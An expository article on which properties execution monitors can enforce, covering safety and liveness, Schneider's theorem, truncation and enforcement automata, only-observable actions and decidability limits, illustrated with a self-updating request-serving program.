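# Which properties execution monitors can enforce: safety, liveness and goals

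## What a monitor sees, and the difference between safety and liveness

In execution monitoring, a separate mechanism called the execution monitor observes each action a running program attempts and can intervene before the action takes effect. Firewalls work this way, and so do the parts of an operating system that check whether a program may open a file. A monitor needs no model of the program. Without one, it has a record of what the program has done so far but no information about what the program will do next.

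Fred Schneider proved in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that a monitor which can only stop the program can enforce only safety properties, roughly the requirements that some bad thing never happens. Much of what people want from software, such as finishing the job or treating its users alike, is not a safety property. Later researchers gave monitors further powers, such as holding an action back or adding one, and worked out which requirements they could then enforce. This matters more for programs that replace their own code, because the monitor may still be running after the code its designers saw is gone. Whether a monitor can enforce a requirement depends largely on the requirement's logical form.

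### A program that updates itself

Take a program that serves users' requests and may install new versions of itself. It is the target, the usual word for the program under a monitor's watch. Its observable actions are request(n), the arrival of request number n; serve(n), the answer to that request; pass(v), when version v passes its tests; install(v), when version v goes into use; done, the completion of one particular migration job, say the transfer of all user records to a new database; and tick, the passing of one second on the clock. The target can also halt. Its owner has six rules in mind:

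- The tested-install rule: the target installs no version before that version has passed its tests.
- The every-request-served rule: the target serves each request at some time.
- The ten-step rule: the target serves each request within ten steps, counting only its own actions.
- The ten-second rule: the target serves each request within ten seconds.
- The job-done rule: the target completes the migration job at some time.
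- The equal-treatment rule: two groups of users wait equally long on average, over all the runs the target might have.

A trace is the sequence of observable actions in one execution. One trace of this target might begin

request(1), pass(2), install(2), serve(1), request(2), …

and go on for ever, or end when the target halts. (Only the ten-second rule needs the clock. When the trace includes ticks, they carry on after the target has halted; otherwise they can stay out of the trace.) A prefix is an initial finite part of a trace, and a prefix is all a monitor has seen at any moment.

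A property is a requirement that each trace meets or breaks independently of the others. Formally, it is the set of traces that meet it. Every rule on the list is a property except the equal-treatment rule, which is a hyperproperty, a requirement on a program's whole set of traces.

A monitor also sees only the actions that someone has arranged for it to see. Schneider gives the example of a rule against sending messages after reading a file. There may be many ways to send a message, some of them deep inside the target, and the rule works as intended only if the definition of "send" covers them all. Likewise, if new code can come into use without producing an install(v) action, the tested-install rule can hold on every trace while untested code runs.

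### Safety and liveness

Leslie Lamport distinguished the two main classes of properties, safety and liveness, in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977). A safety property states that something will not happen, and a liveness property states that something must happen. The standard example of a safety property is partial correctness, which means that a program that starts with correct input cannot stop with a wrong output. The standard example of a liveness property is termination. Lamport recalls in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (2024) that Robert Floyd had shown how to prove both for single-process programs in 1967. Few programs with several processes should ever terminate, so the two properties needed generalising.

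The 1977 wording was informal. Lamport defined safety formally in 1984, and Alpern and Schneider defined liveness formally in *Defining Liveness* (1985). Their definitions use infinite sequences of program states; if a program terminates, they repeat its final state forever. The definitions below use actions instead of states and allow finite traces, following *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005). Let T be the set of all traces, finite and infinite, and F the set of finite traces. The notation σᵢ means the first i actions of a trace σ, and αβ means α followed by β, where β may be empty.

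A property P is a safety property if

∀σ ∈ T: σ ∉ P ⇒ ∃i ∀β ∈ T: σᵢβ ∉ P

Whenever a trace violates P, it reaches a point from which no continuation can satisfy P.

A property P is a liveness property if

∀α ∈ F ∃β ∈ T: αβ ∈ P

In words: whatever has happened so far, some continuation still satisfies P.

Alpern and Schneider argue that no definition of liveness more permissive than this one would do. If some prefix had no satisfying continuation, that prefix would be a bad thing that the property rules out, so the property would be at least partly about safety. They also considered narrower definitions and rejected them. One required that any satisfying execution still satisfy the property when any prefix is added in front of it. Guaranteed service fails that test because an execution with no requests satisfies the property, but if a single request is added in front, that request is never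 answered.

A "bad thing" happens at an identifiable point, but a "good thing" need not, because it may consist of infinitely many events, as when a process must keep making progress forever.

The continuation β ranges over every conceivable sequence of actions, including those this target could never produce. That is the right choice for a monitor that knows nothing about the target's code. An observer with a model of the target can sometimes reach a verdict earlier. *Runtime Verification*, a set of lecture notes (Bollig, 2026), covers this setting, where a verdict depends only on the executions that the model allows and that fit the observations so far. For example, an observer who knew that the target contained no installation code could conclude before the first action that the target would never break the tested-install rule.

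The tested-install rule is a safety property. A trace that breaks it contains some install(v) with no pass(v) before it. No continuation of the prefix that ends at that install can satisfy the rule, because a test passed afterwards comes too late.

The every-request-served rule is a liveness property because the target could still serve every request in the queue, however long the queue has grown. A trace can break the rule, for instance if request 7 waits forever, but the breach doesn't happen at any particular moment. The job-done rule is also a liveness property, because the action *done* can be added to any prefix that lacks it.

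### Success that a monitor can confirm and failure that it cannot

No prefix can refute either of those liveness rules, but they differ in a way that matters when reading a monitor's output. In Bollig's account, a monitor that only reports gives one of three verdicts after each action. The verdict is true if the property is now certain to hold, false if it is now certain to fail, and "?" otherwise.

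For the job-done rule, the verdict is "?" until the action done appears, and true from then on, whatever follows. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) calls this type of requirement a guarantee property, meaning that every trace that satisfies it has a finite prefix that confirms this. A monitor for this rule can report success, but it can never give the verdict false while the target is running, because the job might still finish even after a year without progress.

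If the monitor can see that the target has halted for good, it knows the trace is over and can detect the failure. If it cannot tell a halted target from a slow one, it can reach a verdict in fewer cases than if targets never halted. For example, a policy might require that the target's first action not be an install. If the target always acts eventually, its first action shows whether it complied. If the target may halt before doing anything, the monitor may wait forever without a verdict. Amjad and colleagues note that once finite traces count as complete behaviours, a monitor is guaranteed to reach a verdict only for the two trivial properties, the one that every trace satisfies and the one that no trace satisfies.

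The every-request-served rule is harder still, because no prefix settles it in either direction. Take any prefix. Continue it with one more request and never serve anyone again, and the rule fails. Continue it by serving everyone in the queue and let no more requests arrive, and the rule holds. Amjad and colleagues run this argument for the general pattern "every request is eventually acknowledged" and conclude that no run-time monitor will ever be useful for it. That is right about monitors that deliver verdicts. (It leaves open what a monitor could do that acts on the target.)

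One proposed remedy is to give a provisional verdict, which judges the run as though it ended now and may change with the next action. Amjad and colleagues criticise this remedy using the example of a light that flashes on and off forever. The light meets the requirement that it be on infinitely often, but the provisional verdict flips with every flash. The running example has the same problem. The provisional verdict on the rule that every request is served would be "kept" whenever the queue is empty and "broken" whenever somebody is waiting, so a busy, healthy service would appear to break the rule most of the time.

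### What a deadline changes

A limit on the wait makes the requirement a safety property. If request(7) arrives and the target then takes ten actions of its own, none of which is serve(7), no continuation can satisfy the ten-step rule, so the rule is a safety property. The ten-second rule is also one, because no continuation can satisfy it once ten ticks have followed a request without an answer. Schneider makes this point about availability, the requirement that nobody be denied a resource forever. Availability is not a safety property as it stands, but it becomes one if a maximum waiting time replaces "forever".

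As safety properties, the bounded rules only forbid ten steps (or seconds) from passing while a request waits. A target that takes a request and then hangs never breaks the ten-step rule, because it takes no further steps. Schneider gives a commercial example of the same gap. A safety property can forbid a seller, once paid, from doing anything except delivering the service, but a seller who takes the money and stops altogether still complies.

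The clock closes this gap for the ten-second rule, because time passes whether or not the target does anything. Henzinger (1992) observed in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later* that a response within a set time has many characteristics of safety, although a response "eventually" is a textbook case of liveness, and attributed this to time advancing by itself. If the clock always advances, "no ten seconds pass while a request waits" and "the target serves each request within ten seconds" are equivalent.

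A deadline is also stricter than the rule it replaces. An answer on the eleventh step breaks the ten-step rule but not the rule that every request must eventually be served. Raising the bound to a thousand steps would not make the two rules equivalent, because any fixed bound excludes some traces in which every request is eventually answered.

### Every property has a safety part and a liveness part

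The only property that is both a safety property and a liveness property is the one every trace satisfies. Many requirements are neither, but Alpern and Schneider proved that every property P is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property. Their proof uses topology, though the result can also be proved directly using prefixes.

Let S be the set of traces whose every prefix has some continuation in P. S is a safety property, because any trace outside S has a prefix with no continuation in P, and all continuations of that prefix are outside S too. It is the smallest safety property that contains P. Let L be the set of traces that are in P or outside S. A trace that is in both S and L must be in P, and every trace in P is in both, so P is the conjunction of S and L. L is a liveness property because every finite prefix has a continuation in L. If the prefix has a continuation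 in P, that continuation is in L. If it has none, all its continuations are outside S and therefore in L. Amjad and colleagues have since proved the theorem another way and checked it in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL.

Now let P be the combined requirement "never install an untested version, and complete the job". A prefix that contains an untested install has no continuation in P. Any other prefix can be continued to satisfy P by adding done and stopping, so S is exactly the tested-install rule. The construction gives L as "the target completes the job, or at some time installs an untested version". This is weaker than the job-done rule, but the extra clause makes no difference once S holds, so the plain job-done rule serves equally well as the liveness part. The safety part is more informative because it covers every way a prefix can already have made P impossible to satisfy.

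The conjunction of two safety properties is always a safety property, but the conjunction of two liveness properties may not be a liveness property. For example, "from some time on, the target installs nothing more" and "the target never stops installing new versions" are both liveness properties, so no prefix refutes either one, yet no trace satisfies both. If an owner asked for both, a monitor that checked them separately would never raise an alarm.

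### Soundness and transparency

So far the monitor has only watched. A monitor that intervenes turns one trace into another: the target attempts σ, and the outside world sees τ. Ligatti and colleagues require two things of a monitor that enforces a property P:

- Soundness: τ ∈ P, whatever σ was.
- Transparency: if σ ∈ P, then τ is equivalent to σ.

Which traces count as equivalent depends on the system. Two traces that differ only in the order of two answers might be equivalent, provided that no property under consideration holds for one and fails for the other. The strictest definition requires τ and σ to be identical.

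Soundness and transparency are each easy to meet without the other. A monitor that blocks every action is sound for the tested-install rule, since a target that does nothing installs nothing untested. It is also sound for any other safety rule except one that even the empty trace breaks. But such a monitor is useless, and only transparency rules it out. A monitor that allows every action is perfectly transparent but prevents nothing. For the job-done rule, blocking every action isn't even sound, because the job never gets done.

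Some work drops transparency and requires only soundness, which Ligatti and colleagues call conservative enforcement. Even the full definition requires a monitor to preserve a trace only if the whole trace is valid. Suppose the target serves users faultlessly for a year and then attempts one untested install. A transparent monitor will have let the year's service through, because the run might have ended there and been valid. After the attempt, the output only has to stay valid. The monitor may drop the install and let the target carry on, or it may shut the target down with the migration job half finished. Under this definition, both responses enforce the tested-install rule equally well.

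## Why a monitor that can only stop a program enforces only safety properties

The simplest way to enforce a rule is to stop the target just before it breaks the rule. Schneider's theorem concerns mechanisms that can do only this, a class he called EM, for execution monitoring. EM includes firewalls, as well as security kernels and most other protection built into operating systems and hardware. The target can be anything from a single object to a whole system, and a step in its execution can be as small as a memory access or as large as a method call.

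An execution monitoring (EM) mechanism has no information about the target's later steps or about other executions the target might have had. Compilers and theorem-provers are not EM mechanisms, because they analyse a program's text to reach conclusions about all its executions at once. Tools that rewrite a program before it runs are not EM mechanisms either. Schneider left open how much more a mechanism could enforce if it had such extra information.

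Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider point out in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (2006) that a monitor must be able to look at least one step ahead, since otherwise it could react to a forbidden action only after the action had happened.

### Three conditions on an enforceable policy

Schneider identified three conditions that a policy must meet for an EM mechanism to enforce it. Let P be the set of traces that the policy accepts. As before, T is the set of all traces, F is the set of finite traces, and σᵢ is the first i actions of the trace σ.

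- The single-trace condition: a target satisfies the policy exactly when every one of its traces is in P.
- The no-repair condition: ∀α ∈ F: α ∉ P ⇒ ∀β ∈ T: αβ ∉ P
- The finite-detection condition: ∀σ ∈ T: σ ∉ P ⇒ ∃i: σᵢ ∉ P

The single-trace condition holds because the monitor watches one execution and has no record of any other. It can use only that execution to decide whether to accept or reject it, so the policy must be a property.

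The no-repair condition, that no continuation of a violating trace satisfies the policy, is less obvious. Suppose a finite trace α violates the policy but some continuation αβ satisfies it. If the monitor lets the target complete α, the target may halt there, leaving a trace that violates the policy. If the monitor stops the target before it completes α, it also prevents αβ, which was acceptable. Schneider argues that the mechanism must prohibit α because it cannot be sure that β will follow. Prohibiting α also prohibits every continuation of α, so the policy the mechanism enforces has no repairable violations.

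Finite detection holds because a monitor rejects a trace by stopping the target after finitely many steps. If it never stops the target at any prefix of an infinite trace, it has accepted the whole trace.

For a policy that is a property, no-repair and finite detection together are equivalent to safety. If P satisfies both conditions, then any σ outside P has a prefix σᵢ that is also outside P, by finite detection, and every continuation of σᵢ is outside P, by no-repair. P is therefore a safety property by definition. Conversely, if P is a safety property and σ is outside it, some prefix σᵢ has no continuation in P. Since σᵢ counts as a continuation of itself, it is outside P, which gives finite detection. If σ is finite, every continuation of σ also continues σᵢ and so is outside P, which gives no-repair.

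Schneider therefore proved that no EM mechanism can enforce a policy that is not a safety property. He did not claim that EM mechanisms can enforce every safety property. A monitor that can only stop the target cannot enforce some of them, for example because a clock keeps running after the target has stopped.

Three of the target's six rules fail a condition. The equal-treatment rule fails the single-trace condition, because no single run shows whether two groups wait equally long on average over all runs. The job-done and every-request-served rules fail the no-repair condition. A target that halts after request(1), serve(1) breaks the job-done rule, but adding done to the trace would satisfy it. Similarly, request(1) alone breaks the every-request-served rule, but request(1), serve(1) satisfies it.

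Both of those rules meet the finite-detection condition. An infinite trace that never contains `done` has finite prefixes that lack it, starting with the empty one. A monitor that treated every such prefix as a violation would detect every failure, but it would also stop every target before the job could finish.

All six rules satisfy finite detection, but the requirement "from some time on, the target installs nothing more", from the discussion of conjunctions, does not. Every finite trace satisfies this requirement, because a target that has halted installs nothing more. Only a trace with infinitely many installs violates it, and since every prefix of that trace is finite, the monitor never observes a violation that would justify stopping the target.

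### Monitors as automata

Schneider modeled these monitors as security automata. A security automaton has a countable set of states, some of them initial, a set of input symbols that stand for the target's steps, and a transition function that gives the possible next states for each state and symbol. It runs alongside the target and takes each step the target is about to make as an input symbol. If the automaton has a transition for that symbol, the target takes the step and the automaton changes state. If it has none, the monitor terminates the target.

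His first example is the rule against sending messages after reading a file. Two states are enough:

| Current state | FileRead | Send | Any other step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No file read yet | Move to "File read" | Stay | Stay |
| File read | Stay | No transition: terminate | Stay |

Suppose the target attempts Send, FileRead, Print. The automaton stays in its initial state for Send, moves to "File read" on FileRead and stays there for Print, so all three steps go ahead. If the target instead attempts FileRead, Print, Send, Print, the automaton is in the state "File read" when it reaches Send, and it has no transition for Send from that state. The mechanism therefore terminates the target, and only FileRead, Print is visible from outside.

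An automaton for the tested-install rule needs more memory. Its state is the set of versions that have passed their tests, initially empty. The action pass(v) adds v to the set, install(v) has a transition only if v is in the set, and every other action leaves the state unchanged. Such automata have too many states to draw, so Schneider writes them as a few variables with rules for updating them. One of his examples is an access-control system whose state records every user, every object and who holds which rights. Granting or revoking a right is a step that changes the state, so permissions can change throughout a run while the rule for changing them stays fixed.

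Running an automaton beside every instruction of a program would be slow, but Schneider points out that the monitor can skip any step that would leave the automaton's state unchanged. In the file example, it needs to check only for FileRead until the first file has been read, and only for Send afterwards. He and Erlingsson built prototypes for Intel x86 code and for Java that insert the automaton's checks into the target program's code.

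The commercial example from the discussion of deadlines also has an automaton, whose symbols include pay(C), when customer C requests and pays for a service, and serve(C), when C receives it. After pay(C), the automaton has a transition only for serve(C). If the seller's program takes the payment and then attempts anything else, the monitor terminates it, and the visible trace ends at pay(C), just as if the program had halted by itself. A guarantee of service after payment fails the no-repair condition, because the trace pay(C) violates the guarantee and adding serve(C) repairs the violation.

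### Exactly which safety properties

Ligatti and colleagues turned Schneider's upper bound into an exact result, which appears in its fuller form in their longer paper of 2009. They model a stopping monitor as a truncation automaton. For each action the target attempts, it either accepts the action and moves to a new state or halts the target, and an algorithm must be able to compute which. Transparency here has its strictest meaning, so a valid trace must come out unchanged. A truncation automaton enforces a property P if and only if

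- P is a safety property,
- the empty trace is in P, and
- some algorithm decides, for every finite trace, whether it is in P.

To see that the conditions are necessary, suppose a truncation automaton enforces P. If the target does nothing, the output is the empty trace, so by soundness the empty trace is in P. Now take any σ outside P. The automaton cannot let all of σ through, so it halts the target at some action i. At that point it has read only σᵢ, so it cuts short every continuation of σᵢ, and by transparency none of them can be in P. P is therefore a safety property. The automaton also provides the algorithm for deciding whether a finite trace is in P, because the trace is in P exactly when the automaton lets all of it through.

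Conversely, suppose P meets the three conditions. An automaton can then enforce P by recording the trace so far and checking, whenever the target attempts an action, whether the trace with that action added is in P. It accepts the action if so and halts the target if not. Every finite output is in P because the empty trace is in P and the automaton has checked each addition. Every infinite output is also in P. Otherwise, safety would give it a prefix with no continuation in P, and the automaton would have halted the target before it completed that prefix. The automaton leaves valid traces unchanged because every prefix of a valid trace is valid when P is a safety property.

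The condition on the empty trace rules out only one safety property, the one that no trace satisfies. If the empty trace violates a safety property, so does every other trace, because every trace continues the empty one.

Decidability, which Schneider left implicit, matters more. Hamlen and colleagues credit Viswanathan (2000) with making it explicit, and they show why it is necessary using a monitor that can read the target's program text. For such a monitor, the requirement that a program eventually halts meets all three of Schneider's conditions, because the monitor could reject at the first step any program that would run forever. But no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will halt, so no real monitor could enforce the requirement this way.

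Judging a finite record of a program's execution is far easier than judging the program itself. Hamlen and colleagues give the example of a policy that a program must never write to the boot sector, the part of a disk from which a computer starts. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it will ever do so, but a monitor can wait until the program attempts the write and then intervene. However, the monitor may detect the violation very late, after the program has done work that somebody has to undo. Checking the program text, where possible, gives an answer before the program starts.

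Many practical security policies are safety properties. Ligatti and colleagues list access control, isolation of faulty software modules, and "Chinese Wall" policies, which let an accountant open the files of either of two competing companies but not both.

### Combining monitors and tightening rules

Several stopping monitors that watch the same target together enforce the conjunction of their policies. Under truncation, their combined output is the shortest of the outputs they would have produced separately, so it is a prefix of each of the others. For a safety property, every prefix of a valid trace is also valid, so the combined output satisfies all the policies. An owner can therefore split a complicated policy into simple parts and place each monitor where the relevant steps occur. Schneider suggests giving each machine in a distributed system its own automaton, so that enforcing one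 machine's policy requires trust in that machine alone.

A monitor can also enforce a rule indirectly by enforcing a stricter one. Suppose P is not a safety property, but it contains a safety property S. A monitor that enforces S never allows a violation of P. It is sound for P but not transparent, because it also stops some traces that P allows. Schneider notes that mechanisms said to prevent information leaks work this way. He also warns that the stricter policy may forbid too much, since the policy that forbids every execution implies every other policy.

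A substitute's drawbacks depend on which condition the original rule fails. The rule "from some time on, the target installs nothing more" fails finite detection, and "the target installs at most a hundred versions" can replace it. The substitute wrongly stops a target that would have installed 101 versions and then no more, but the owner can raise the limit. Hamlen and colleagues describe the same tradeoff for a program checker that accepts only programs that finish within 100 steps. It never accepts a program that runs forever, but it also rejects programs that would have finished later.

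Rules that fail no-repair are much harder to replace with a safety property. A safety property contains every prefix of each of its traces, so all of a substitute's prefixes must satisfy the original rule too. In the seller example, one substitute is "no payment before service". It guarantees that every paying customer has been served, but it forbids the usual order, in which the customer pays first, and it moves the risk to the seller.

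The only substitutes for the every-request-served rule are useless because they forbid all requests. Any trace that contains a request has a prefix that ends with that request unanswered, and this prefix breaks the rule, so no safety property inside the rule can contain the trace. The job-done rule has no substitute that a monitor could enforce. The empty trace breaks the rule, so the only safety property inside it rejects every trace.

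Adding a deadline does not solve this problem, because a target that stops acting never breaks the ten-step rule. A stopping monitor enforces the rule on a slow target by halting it before it can answer late, so the target never answers at all.

### Faults of commission and faults of omission

Rushby (1989) had reached a similar conclusion informally in *Kernels for Safety?*, a paper for a 1986 symposium. Secure systems often rely on a security kernel, a small trusted component that controls what all the other software can do. Rushby asked whether a kernel could guarantee properties other than security and concluded that it could rule out certain faults of commission, in which a system does something it should not.

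In a later survey, *Critical System Properties* (1993), Rushby contrasted these with faults of omission, in which a system fails to do something it should. A kernel can influence the software above it only by withholding facilities. If the kernel offers no way to perform some action and no other way exists, no program can perform it. A kernel can ensure that "ready", "aim" and "fire" happen in that order, but not that the processes responsible carry out their tasks correctly.

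Ammann (1994), in *A Safety Kernel For Traffic Light Control*, gives Rushby's formal condition for a kernel that maintains a requirement P:

∀α ∈ op*: P(α)

Here op* is the set of all sequences of operations, whether they come from inside the kernel or outside it. P has to hold before the first operation and after every operation, however badly the rest of the software behaves. A requirement that starts out false and becomes true later, such as the completion of a job, does not qualify because it is false before the first operation.

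Ammann applied the idea to traffic lights. The kernel must ensure that at least one light is red for every pair of conflicting directions, and that a light has been yellow for a set time before it turns red. If every light stays red forever, the kernel meets both requirements, but no traffic moves.

Schneider acknowledged that Rushby had already concluded that kernels can enforce safety properties but not liveness properties. He objected that Rushby's argument depended on the particular operations a kernel provides and did not isolate the conditions behind the result. The three conditions apply to any mechanism that watches a program's steps, whether or not it is in a kernel.

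### Monitors that do more than halt

Real monitors often do something other than halt the target. The traffic lights that Ammann describes have a hardware unit that watches for conflicting signals and, when it finds a fault, forces the lights into a flashing mode instead of switching them off. Ligatti and colleagues observe that most monitoring systems in use let policy authors run arbitrary code in response to a violation. If so, a theorem about monitors that can only halt the target might seem to have little bearing on practice.

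Schneider considered one version of this objection. A monitor could notify the target that a step is unacceptable and let it try another, rather than terminate it. This works well for many rules. For example, a target that attempts an untested install can receive an error message and go back to serving requests. But it may not work for other safety rules. Suppose request(1) has waited through nine of the target's own actions and the target has no answer ready. Any action it takes next would violate the ten-step rule, so it must stop.

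He concluded that letting monitors choose between notifying and halting does not change the class of policies they can enforce, but requiring them always to notify would shrink it. He also concluded that the class stays the same if monitors can replace an unacceptable step with an acceptable one, as the traffic-light unit does.

This reply is convincing for monitors that release each accepted action immediately. The visible trace may end at any moment, whatever such a monitor does about a bad step, so it has to be valid at every moment. The no-repair condition depends on this requirement. The requirement no longer applies if the monitor can hold actions back, because an invalid prefix then need not become visible. Such a monitor could hold the customer's payment until the seller delivers and only then release both.

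Ligatti and colleagues report that many security researchers believed no monitor could enforce more than safety properties, however it was able to intervene. They showed that this is true of truncation automata but not of monitors that can suppress and insert actions. Other researchers dropped other assumptions that Schneider had made. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015) describes work on monitors that have advance information about the target's possible paths, and on monitors that can observe some actions but not prevent them.

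## Safety properties that a stopping monitor still cannot enforce

Most safety properties an owner is likely to write down meet the three conditions in the exact result for truncation automata. But the result assumes that the monitor can prevent any action, that halting the target leaves no mark on the trace, and that the monitor can remember everything that has happened. Where these assumptions don't hold, a stopping monitor cannot enforce some ordinary safety properties, including the ten-second rule. The decidability condition also excludes more properties than it may seem to.

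### Actions that a monitor cannot prevent

A monitor can enforce the ten-step rule by halting a slow target, but this does not work for the ten-second rule. If request(7) has waited nine seconds without an answer, halting the target does not prevent the tenth tick, which will break the rule. Halting earlier would only remove the last chance of an answer. Schneider wrote in 2000 that stopping an individual clock does not stop the passage of time, and concluded that no EM mechanism can enforce a maximum waiting time in seconds.

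*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues; conference paper 2012, journal version 2013) builds this distinction into the theory. It divides actions into controllable ones, which the monitor can prevent by terminating the target, and those the monitor can only observe, such as clock ticks. If an only-observable action violates the policy, the monitor detects the violation but cannot prevent it.

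Let O be the set of only-observable actions, and let U be the set of traces that can occur at all, together with all their prefixes. To express that time never stops, for example, U can contain the infinite traces with infinitely many ticks, and the finite prefixes of those traces. The refined definition of safety is

∀σ ∈ U: σ ∉ P ⇒ ∃i: σᵢ does not end in an action from O, and ∀β ∈ T: σᵢβ ∉ P ∩ U

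The requirement on how σᵢ ends is new. Since the condition applies to finite traces as well as infinite ones, only a controllable action, which the monitor could have refused, can make a trace impossible to continue without violating the property.

Basin and colleagues proved that, if an algorithm can decide which finite traces are in U, a stopping monitor can enforce P exactly when

- P is a safety property in this refined sense,
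- some algorithm decides, for every finite trace, whether it has a continuation in P ∩ U, and
- the empty trace is in P.

If every action is controllable and every trace can occur, these conditions are the same as those for truncation automata. The proof is similar, except that the monitor can stop a violating trace only at a controllable action. It never has to block an only-observable action, because under the refined definition such an action cannot make P impossible to satisfy.

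The two example policies use the actions tick, fail, login, request and deliver. The first policy forbids any login for at least three time units after a failure. The second requires a delivery within three time units of each request. The monitor can observe ticks but cannot prevent them. Failures are also treated as only observable, because otherwise the monitor could simply prevent them.

Under the login policy, a login is too early if three or fewer ticks separate it from the failure. Three ticks may span little more than two time units, because the failure can come just before the first tick. Suppose the trace so far is fail, tick, tick and the target attempts a login. The login would violate the policy, but it is controllable, so the monitor terminates the target before it happens. After fail and four ticks, the monitor lets a login through. The monitor only needs to observe failures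 and ticks and be able to prevent logins.

The trace "request, tick, tick, tick" satisfies the delivery policy because a delivery could still come in time, so a transparent monitor has to accept it. If the next action is a fourth tick, the monitor has to accept that too, because it cannot prevent it, and the policy is broken. Both policies are safety properties by the ordinary definition, but only the login policy is one by the refined definition.

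The same policy can be enforceable in one system and unenforceable in another. Basin and colleagues describe a system that must respond to any failure by undoing its previous actions in reverse order before it continues. A second failure partway through the undoing breaks this policy, so a monitor can enforce it if it can prevent failures, but not if it can only observe them. Similarly, in ordinary software, one part of a system can often detect that an administrator has given a user a new role but cannot prevent it, although it can still block what the user then attempts.

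In the running example, a stopping monitor can enforce the tested-install rule if it can prevent install(v), even if it can only observe pass(v). If a separate deployment service puts new versions into use and only notifies the monitor, the rule is still a safety property, but the monitor cannot enforce it.

*Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* makes the same point about Schneider's rule against sending messages after reading a file. A monitor can enforce that rule only if it can delete or control every action that might violate it. *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (2024) labels each kind of event in a system as observable, suppressable or causable, according to what the system does and how it connects to the monitor. A monitor can enforce a rule that data use requires prior consent if data use is suppressable. To meet a deadline by acting itself, a monitor would need the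 required action to be causable.

Some monitors cannot prevent forbidden actions. Java-MaC, an early tool for checking running Java programs against formal rules, sends its observations to a separate monitor, and the target keeps running during the check. Kannan, Kim and colleagues explain in *A Retrospective Look at the Monitoring and Checking (MaC) Framework* that they chose this design to disturb the target's timing as little as possible. An action may therefore have already taken effect when the monitor detects that it was forbidden.

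Even reporting a missed deadline takes some care in such a design. The monitor can infer the miss from the timestamp on a later observation. But if the target produces no more observations after the deadline, the monitor never reports the violation unless it has its own clock. If it has one, the designers have to make assumptions about how closely that clock agrees with the target's and how long observations take to arrive.

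### Testing whether a rule is enforceable

Owners can easily check in advance whether a monitor can enforce a simple rule. A finite automaton for the delivery policy has one state for "no request waiting" and four more for a request that has waited through zero, one, two or three ticks. The last state has no transition for a tick, so another tick would violate the policy. The monitor can observe ticks but not prevent them, so it cannot enforce the policy.

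This automaton is deterministic, meaning it has at most one next state for each action. For finite automata in general, Basin and colleagues proved that the problem is PSPACE-complete. An algorithm can solve it with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the automaton, and it is at least as hard as every other problem solvable within such a limit. If the rule is enforceable, the construction also yields a monitor. The monitor tracks the states the automaton could be in, discards those from which the rule can no longer hold, and terminates the target when a controllable action would leave none. For rules in a temporal logic with explicit time limits, the problem is EXPSPACE-complete, so the memory required can grow exponentially.

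The problem becomes undecidable for context-free policies, which are those that a finite automaton with a stack can describe. The undo policy is one, since the monitor has to match each undo with an earlier action. The proof works even with only two actions, both controllable. For any such automaton A, we can define a policy that accepts the empty trace, every infinite trace and the finite traces that A accepts. Any finite trace that violates this policy can be extended to an infinite trace, which the policy accepts. Violations of a safety property can't be repaired this way, so the policy is a safety property only if no trace violates it, which means that A accepts every non-empty finite trace. No algorithm can decide this for every A.

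This result concerns an algorithm that would have to work for every context-free policy. The undo policy itself is enforceable when failures are controllable, and a person can prove that it is.

### When halting is itself the violation

In the model of truncation automata, a target that halts leaves a finite trace. Hamlen and colleagues instead record termination as an event that repeats forever once the program has ended. This makes "the program never terminates" a safety property, where the bad thing is the termination event, which is trivial to detect in a finite record. The policy meets all of Schneider's conditions as well as the decidability requirement, but a monitor whose only response is termination cannot enforce it, because stopping a target that is about to terminate also causes the termination event.

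The same is true of any policy that requires the target to do X before it terminates. In the running example, the owner might add a rule that the target must not halt while a request is waiting. If the target tries to halt with request(7) in the queue, a stopping monitor cannot keep it running.

A stopping monitor can enforce the tested-install rule alone, but not together with this new rule. Suppose the target attempts an untested install while request(7) is waiting. The monitor breaks the tested-install rule if it allows the install and the new rule if it halts the target. A monitor that could block the install and leave the target running would not have to break either rule.

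Hamlen and colleagues generalise the point to monitors that can respond in ways other than stopping the program. A monitor cannot enforce a policy that forbids all of its possible interventions, because it can only replace one forbidden sequence of events with another.

A monitor can also intervene too late. For example, a service might lend a resource to untrusted programs but be unable to take it back or halt a program that is using it. Each program announces when it has finished with the resource, and the service may then lend it to another program. The policy is that no program uses the resource after announcing that it has finished.

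A monitor can easily recognise when a program uses a resource after announcing that it has finished with that resource. But by then the service may already have lent the resource to a second program, giving both access to it. To prevent this, the monitor would have to block the announcement whenever the program might use the resource again, and no algorithm can decide for every program whether it might.

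The criteria "used after release" and "might be used after release" classify programs identically, because any program with an execution that fails one also has an execution that fails the other. They differ in when the monitor has to act, which Schneider's conditions do not capture. Hamlen and colleagues therefore argue that a mechanism enforces a policy only if the combined behavior of the target and the monitor, including the monitor's interventions, satisfies it. They suggest recording interventions as events, so that a policy can state which interventions are unavailable. The soundness condition of Ligatti and colleagues has a similar effect, because it applies to the trace that the monitor outputs.

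### Rules that no algorithm can check

The requirement that a program eventually halts showed earlier why decidability matters, but that example relied on a monitor that reads the target's code. Kim, Kannan and colleagues (2002), in *Computational Analysis of Run-time Monitoring*, constructed a safety property that no monitor can check even though everything relevant is in the trace. The target outputs a string of bits x, then the symbol a, then another string of bits y, and then the symbol b forever. The bits x encode a computer program, and the trace is valid only if that program halts on the input y. (Traces that go on producing bits forever, with or without an a, are also valid.)

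This is a safety property because, if the encoded program does not halt on y, the first b violates the property and no continuation can repair the violation. But to recognise the violation, the monitor would have to determine that the program runs forever, and no algorithm can do that in every case.

The owner of a self-updating program might want a similar rule, "install no version that could run forever on some request". If install(v) identifies the code of version v, this is a safety property, since each forbidden install is a bad thing that happens at a definite moment. But no algorithm can decide for every version whether it complies. The tested-install rule avoids this problem because the monitor only has to check whether an earlier event, pass(v), occurred. It guarantees less, because a version can pass its tests and still run forever on a request that nobody tested.

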